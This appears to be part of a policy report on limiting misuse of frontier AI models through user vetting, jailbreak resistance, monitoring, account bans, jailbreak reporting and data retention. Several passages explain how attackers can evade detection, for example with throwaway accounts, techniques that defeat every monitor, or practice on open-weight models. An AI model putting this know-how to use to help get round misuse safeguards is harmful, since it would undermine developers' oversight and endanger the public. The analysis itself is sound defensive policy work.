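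The companies have responded partly with money. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that OpenAI has set aside $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI describes building its models into security firms' products so that the firms' customers benefit without applying for access. Anthropic lets approved firms use its model in security work for clients if the firms' staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model.

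A better answer, at least for hacking, is that people outside the programme benefit from the repairs its partners make. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who updates the browser is safer. This doesn't help a small company whose flaws are in software it wrote itself, or a security firm that has lost business.

Money doesn't resolve the objection about power either. OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models, write the admission rules and judge the applications. They could favour large customers or turn away a researcher who has embarrassed them, and an outsider would have trouble proving it. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the new application too. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Letting such a body hear appeals would be a sensible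 first step, because it could correct unfair refusals without vetting every applicant.

These objections are good reasons to change who does the vetting but weaker reasons to drop it, since the people left out would gain little from getting Mythos if criminals got it too.

### The public version still has to hold

If a developer vets users for access to a dangerous ability but also offers the public a restricted version of the same model, people can bypass the vetting by jailbreaking the public version. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that GPT-6 Astra's general version refuses to write exploits. Someone who jailbroke it could get much of the help it is meant to refuse, without an ID check.

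An attacker will usually take the cheaper route. If passing the vetting costs V and jailbreaking the public version costs J, the attacker pays the smaller of the two:

cost of access = min(V, J)

Suppose that setting up a convincing security firm costs $50,000 and finding a good jailbreak costs $5,000. Doubling the cost of getting through the vetting achieves nothing, because attackers will simply jailbreak the public model. If better classifiers raise the cost of a jailbreak to $200,000, the fake firm becomes the cheaper route and stricter vetting starts to matter. (A jailbreak may also unlock less than an approved account does, which the formula ignores.)

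However, vetting makes robustness easier to achieve. A company can block nearly all hacking requests in its public model if vetted professional defenders can use a less restricted version. Broad blocks are easier to protect than narrow ones, so the public version should be harder to jailbreak for the same effort.

Vetting users can replace jailbreak resistance only when a model has no public version, as with Mythos Preview between April and June. Jailbreaks then matter only if they come from approved users or from someone using their accounts. Everyone else goes without the model, including programmers and writers who wanted a better one and had no interest in hacking. Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the strongest defensive tools, and approving that many would lose some of the safety of a short list.

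Withholding the model from everyone would remove even the risk from approved users, but for hacking, the harm of doing so seems to outweigh the benefit. Defenders can use the model to repair the flaws that attackers would need, and rivals will probably have a similar model within a year whether or not those flaws have been repaired. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have left those 129,000 flaws for another developer's model to find.

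The benefits and risks of giving selected users access are more closely balanced in biology. A laboratory that uses a model to develop vaccines might help protect people from a pathogen, but one that uses it to develop a heart drug does not. A single misuse could also be impossible to undo. If a developer can't rule out that its model would seriously help someone make a pandemic weapon, it has good reason to give access to only a few laboratories at first, or to none.

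If a model is dangerous mainly because it can hack, its developer could give vetted defenders access first and release a public version only when that version's safeguards pass a stated test. The people repairing software could then use the model while other customers wait.

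## Monitoring use and acting on what is found

A developer could also accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to catch the people using them before they get enough help to do serious harm.

### Blocking an answer or reviewing it later

A classifier that blocks an answer as the model writes it can keep dangerous help from reaching the user. But it has to assess every request within moments, usually without a record of what the same person asked last week. Blocking also lets attackers see at once that an attempt has failed, so they can change it.

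Reviewing conversations after the model has answered can't take back an answer, but the developer can close the account to prevent the next one, and the review can lead the police to the user. The developer also has time to run slower checks, compare many conversations and ask a specialist to read the worst of them. Attackers may not learn that a reviewer has noticed them until they lose the account, which makes it harder to refine their attacks by trial and error.

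Blocking has to work on nearly every dangerous request, whereas review may need to work only once per attacker.

### A plan that tolerates jailbreaks

That difference is the basis of Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2024 with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt thought a developer could manage catastrophic misuse of a hosted model even if it was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models when he first made the argument. His approach does not work for open-weight models.

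For biology, the developer removes virology and similar subjects from the main model's training data, so most customers use a model that knows little about them. It then trains a second version on the removed material and sells access separately, at perhaps five times the price. These customers have to prove their identity, which makes it harder for them to open a second account and easier to prosecute them if they misuse the model.

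Several AI monitors check requests to the second model and its answers. They differ in design and in how much of the conversation they process, so a technique that evades one is less likely to evade the others. Experts then read the most suspicious requests. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and reports them to the FBI. The company also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

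In Greenblatt's example, a weapon project takes 100 requests, and the experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic. Suppose a skilled attacker keeps 95% of their requests out of that group. The chance that the experts see none of the 100 requests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. On average, the first detection is at the 20th request.

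Repeated attempts help an attacker find a jailbreak, but they also give a monitor more chances to detect the attacker. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous requests would be useless for blocking them, yet it could still make a long project very risky for the attacker.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The result depends heavily on how many requests an attacker needs. With the same 5% chance of detection for each request, the figures are:

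| Requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

Greenblatt acknowledges that as few as 1 to 30 requests might be dangerous if a model occasionally gave extremely good advice. He thinks so few requests probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but says this could be a crux. The risk may matter more now than in 2024, because a model that can carry out long tasks on its own needs fewer instructions from the user.

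The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people independently try a 100-request project, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through undetected. To address this, Greenblatt says the company should shut down the biology service or make detection much more reliable if there are ever more than three open FBI investigations into attempts to build a biological weapon with its models.

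Under that rule, with the original numbers and attackers coming one at a time, an average of only 0.024 get through before the developer catches a fourth. But if each attacker needs just 10 requests, about six get through before the fourth is caught. The rule also helps less if many attackers start at once.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each request as a separate chance to catch the attacker. Suppose the monitors catch every request from 5% of attackers and none from the other 95%, who use a technique that defeats the monitors. The average detection rate is still 5% per request, but the developer catches only 5% of attackers, however many requests they make. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, since a technique that works once will often work again.

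Redwood Research's proposal includes a sensible test for this. Several red teams, each with experts in biology and language models, would know the general design of the monitoring but not necessarily its secret details. The developer would have to show that a team making about 50 varied requests would have a very high chance of being detected. This tests whether the system catches a person, which an average detection rate per request doesn't measure.

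Greenblatt also relies on bans to stop attackers from practising. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 work with OpenAI gives this some support. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by the later stages the testers set off many warnings while developing universal attacks on the biology safeguards, so ordinary monitoring would probably have led to a ban. But OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so the work didn't show whether a determined person could have continued with new accounts. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model or another company's product, and arrive with a technique that already works.

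### Do the monitors have to be robust?

Aidan O'Gara, whose writing on adversarial robustness had prompted Greenblatt's proposal, replied that the plan still depended on automated monitors that attackers could fool. More robust software would help any plan except one in which people read everything, so O'Gara estimated the cost of having people do that.

A subscriber paying $20 a month might make 300 requests. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes and cost $6.25 to $18.75 at wages of $5 to $15 an hour. For a service the size of Google Search, with about 3 trillion searches a year, paying a cent to check each one would cost $30 billion, or about two-thirds of O'Gara's estimate of Google's profit from search. A company could survive this expense, but few would take it on voluntarily.

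Checking only the most suspicious requests is far cheaper. Having an expert who earns $150 an hour spend five minutes on one request in every 1,000 would cost $3.75 a month for the same subscriber. The saving is worthwhile only if the monitors flag some of the dangerous requests for review, and O'Gara pointed out that attacks on detection systems often succeed half the time or even every time.

Greenblatt answered that the attackers in those studies had probably been able to practise, and that his plan needed the monitors to catch only a small share of dangerous requests. O'Gara thought the systems of the time could probably do that, but worried that models that accept images would be harder to defend and that attacks on them would regularly evade the monitors more than 95% of the time.

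Greenblatt's example already allows for a monitor that misses 95% of harmful requests. At 99%, the chance of catching someone over 100 requests falls to 63%, provided that each request is still an independent chance of detection. So the two largely agree that modest monitors could be useful, but it remains unclear whether attackers can find a technique that defeats them consistently. Greenblatt has the better argument about how reliable a monitor has to be on a single request. O'Gara is right that monitors still have to resist attack, and a developer that relies on them should have to test them as seriously as it tests the model.

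### Why hacking needs a different plan

Greenblatt treats cybercrime differently because thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. In 2024 he expected models to add to the damage mainly by making this labour cheaper. A few hundred requests could be unacceptable in biology, but he thought a company that wanted to keep cybercrime damage under $100 million might only need to keep the number of criminal requests from exceeding 100,000. That is an average of $1,000 of damage per request.

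A developer also can't easily remove hacking knowledge from a model that writes software, so it can't put hacking ability behind a separate, expensive service. Under Redwood Research's plan, cheap monitors read everything on the main service, while more expensive ones check a random sample and anything that looks suspicious. People might read the most suspicious 0.01%. If customers won't accept identity checks, the developer estimates the total damage from misuse and requires the checks only if that damage grows too large.

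This part of the plan is out of date. Greenblatt assumed that models weren't "massively superhuman" at hacking, and that the damage would therefore come from many requests. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into the UK institute's hardened network at a median cost of $168, and a person can start such a run with very few instructions. The average of $1,000 per request no longer seems safe to rely on.

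On the other hand, a long run gives a monitor many steps to check, even if the user typed only one request. But the monitor has to be able to stop the run automatically, because the attack may be over by the time an expert reads the log the next morning.

Review can still help by changing how the company treats an account. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk, and its monitors use more context for high-risk users. Someone who behaves suspiciously can therefore face stronger blocks later, even if the company doesn't yet have enough evidence for a ban.

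### Whom the companies catch

Companies already ban many accounts. Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same period of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). These totals are a poor measure of dangerous misuse because they include accounts banned for breaking any of the company's terms or for using Claude from an unsupported region. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection.

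Serious cases are much rarer. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for misuse in cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Most had used Claude to help write malware, while 54 had used it to move through computer networks the attackers had already entered. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted and publicly described more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert influence operations.

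Investigators can learn a lot from the prompts of people who misuse a model, though few operations are likely to reveal as much as one described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Accounts in that influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed some of the operation's security concerns.

A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. If someone uses three companies' models for different parts of a project, each company may see too little to recognise it, so sharing warnings could catch people whom better monitoring at one company would miss.

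Bans also work badly when people can easily open new accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that one group developing malware used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions. In Greenblatt's example, the monitors would detect an attacker an average of five times over 100 requests. If each detection only closed a free account, the attacker could lose five accounts and still finish. The 99.4% figure therefore depends on a ban stopping the person, which is why the plan includes identity checks.

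We can't tell from these reports what share of dangerous users the companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss. A large number of bans could come from an excellent monitor or from a poor one facing a lot of abuse.

### How fast developers repair a jailbreak

Monitoring can also help developers find new jailbreaks and repair the safeguards. Redwood Research proposes software that reads jailbreaking forums, tests each new technique and produces training examples for the classifiers, with a person approving any change. The company could then search recent requests for people who had already used the technique.

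Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a report of the most severe kind. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme. Neither company has promised to finish a repair within a fixed time.

There is little evidence on how long repairs take. The fastest case is from July 2025, when the US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with an attack on the model, the flaws let testers take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But these were partly ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to fix than flaws in a model's judgment.

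Anthropic took up to 18 days to block the single technique that led to Fable 5's suspension. It may have worked faster than usual because its model was offline.

Blocking one jailbreak technique may leave similar ones working. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated these attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find others like them. A company can therefore be very good at fixing the jailbreaks reported to it and still have a model that attackers can jailbreak.

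Some jailbreaks go unfixed for much longer. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’* reports on a universal jailbreak that still worked against several leading models months after someone posted it on Reddit. Futurism adds that when the Ben-Gurion University researchers who studied it contacted the developers, some didn't reply and others said their reward programmes didn't cover such jailbreaks.

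The times in these cases range from a day to several months, and there are too few cases to calculate a typical time. They also leave out any jailbreaks that attackers have kept secret.

### Getting reports to the people who can act

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs, after which the researcher who reported the jailbreak could publish the findings and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how long developers took to fix jailbreaks in each model, which would make repair times easier to measure.

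Even a cooperative researcher may be unable to warn every company affected by a jailbreak. To report weapons-related jailbreaks for a reward, a researcher has to be accepted into OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell one company about a jailbreak found through another's programme, though the same technique may work on both companies' models.

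Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

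Google objects that such programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic blocked the reported Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, but the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that a lasting fix is much harder to find. Even a temporary fix protects people while it holds, so Google's objection is a weak reason to refuse reports.

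A clearinghouse would be a target for theft because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, and it would need developers to cooperate. But a small part of the system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the software-security centre that the proposal is modelled on.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

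Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find misuse spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule, which began in June 2026, affects only business customers that could previously use its models without having their data retained.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it keeps under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when software has flagged it, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These limits do protect users' privacy, but 30 days may be too short if a jailbreak is discovered two months after somebody used it. Keeping the data longer would reduce users' privacy.

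Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that they may not be allowed to share, and many regulated businesses found it hard to use models under the new rule. In response, Anthropic announced a system in September 2026 that can keep the records in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans for misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. This should work well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer is the attacker, unless Anthropic also receives the warnings.

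Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention. In the same announcement, it said that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it wasn't enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. So the company accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep customers whose privacy needs it considered legitimate.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. It automatically compares related interactions and reports only the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless a customer chooses to share it when appealing. This protects privacy better than human review, but OpenAI may have to decide whether to restrict an account without seeing what the person asked.

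Thieves may also try to steal stored private conversations, and governments can demand parts of them. Anthropic notes that a US agency can ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though the agency needs a further legal step to obtain it. Greenblatt thinks people should learn not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, much as they don't when they email a contractor. This is reasonable for a specialised biology service, but harder to accept for a chatbot that people also ask about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems.

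Mistakes matter more when a warning can lead to a ban or an FBI report. Suppose 10,000 biologists each make 7,500 requests a year, and experts read 0.1% of them. The experts would read 75,000 requests, nearly all of them innocent. If they mistook one innocent request in 1,000 for attempted bioterrorism, they would wrongly report about 75 scientists a year.

Companies make mistakes with ordinary bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about one in nine appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of wrong bans may be higher, since many people won't appeal. A developer that relies on bans to prevent catastrophes should therefore have a quick appeals process and be surer of its evidence before calling the police than before pausing an account.

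### When detection comes too late

A warning prevents harm only if the developer acts on it before the user has gotten enough help to cause that harm. Suppose the attacker in Greenblatt's example makes 10 requests a day. If a ban takes one day after the first detection, the developer has to detect the attacker within the first 90 requests, which happens 99% of the time. If the ban takes a week, the detection has to come within the first 30 requests, and the chance of that is 78.5%. Greenblatt suggests pausing an account after many suspicious requests while an expert reviews them.

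Monitoring is most useful against harms that build up slowly. A scam network needs new victims and an influence operation needs new posts, so closing their accounts prevents some harm even if the company notices them late. Monitors also have many chances to detect a novice who needs months of help with a pathogen, unless the novice uses a technique that hides every request.

A ban, like a repair, comes too late when the attacker needs only one answer or a few hours of work. By then, a hacker may already have a working exploit, or a trained biologist may have gotten help with the one difficult step. To prevent such harms, the developer has to stop the help from reaching the attacker, either with safeguards that resist jailbreaks or by keeping the ability out of the public version.
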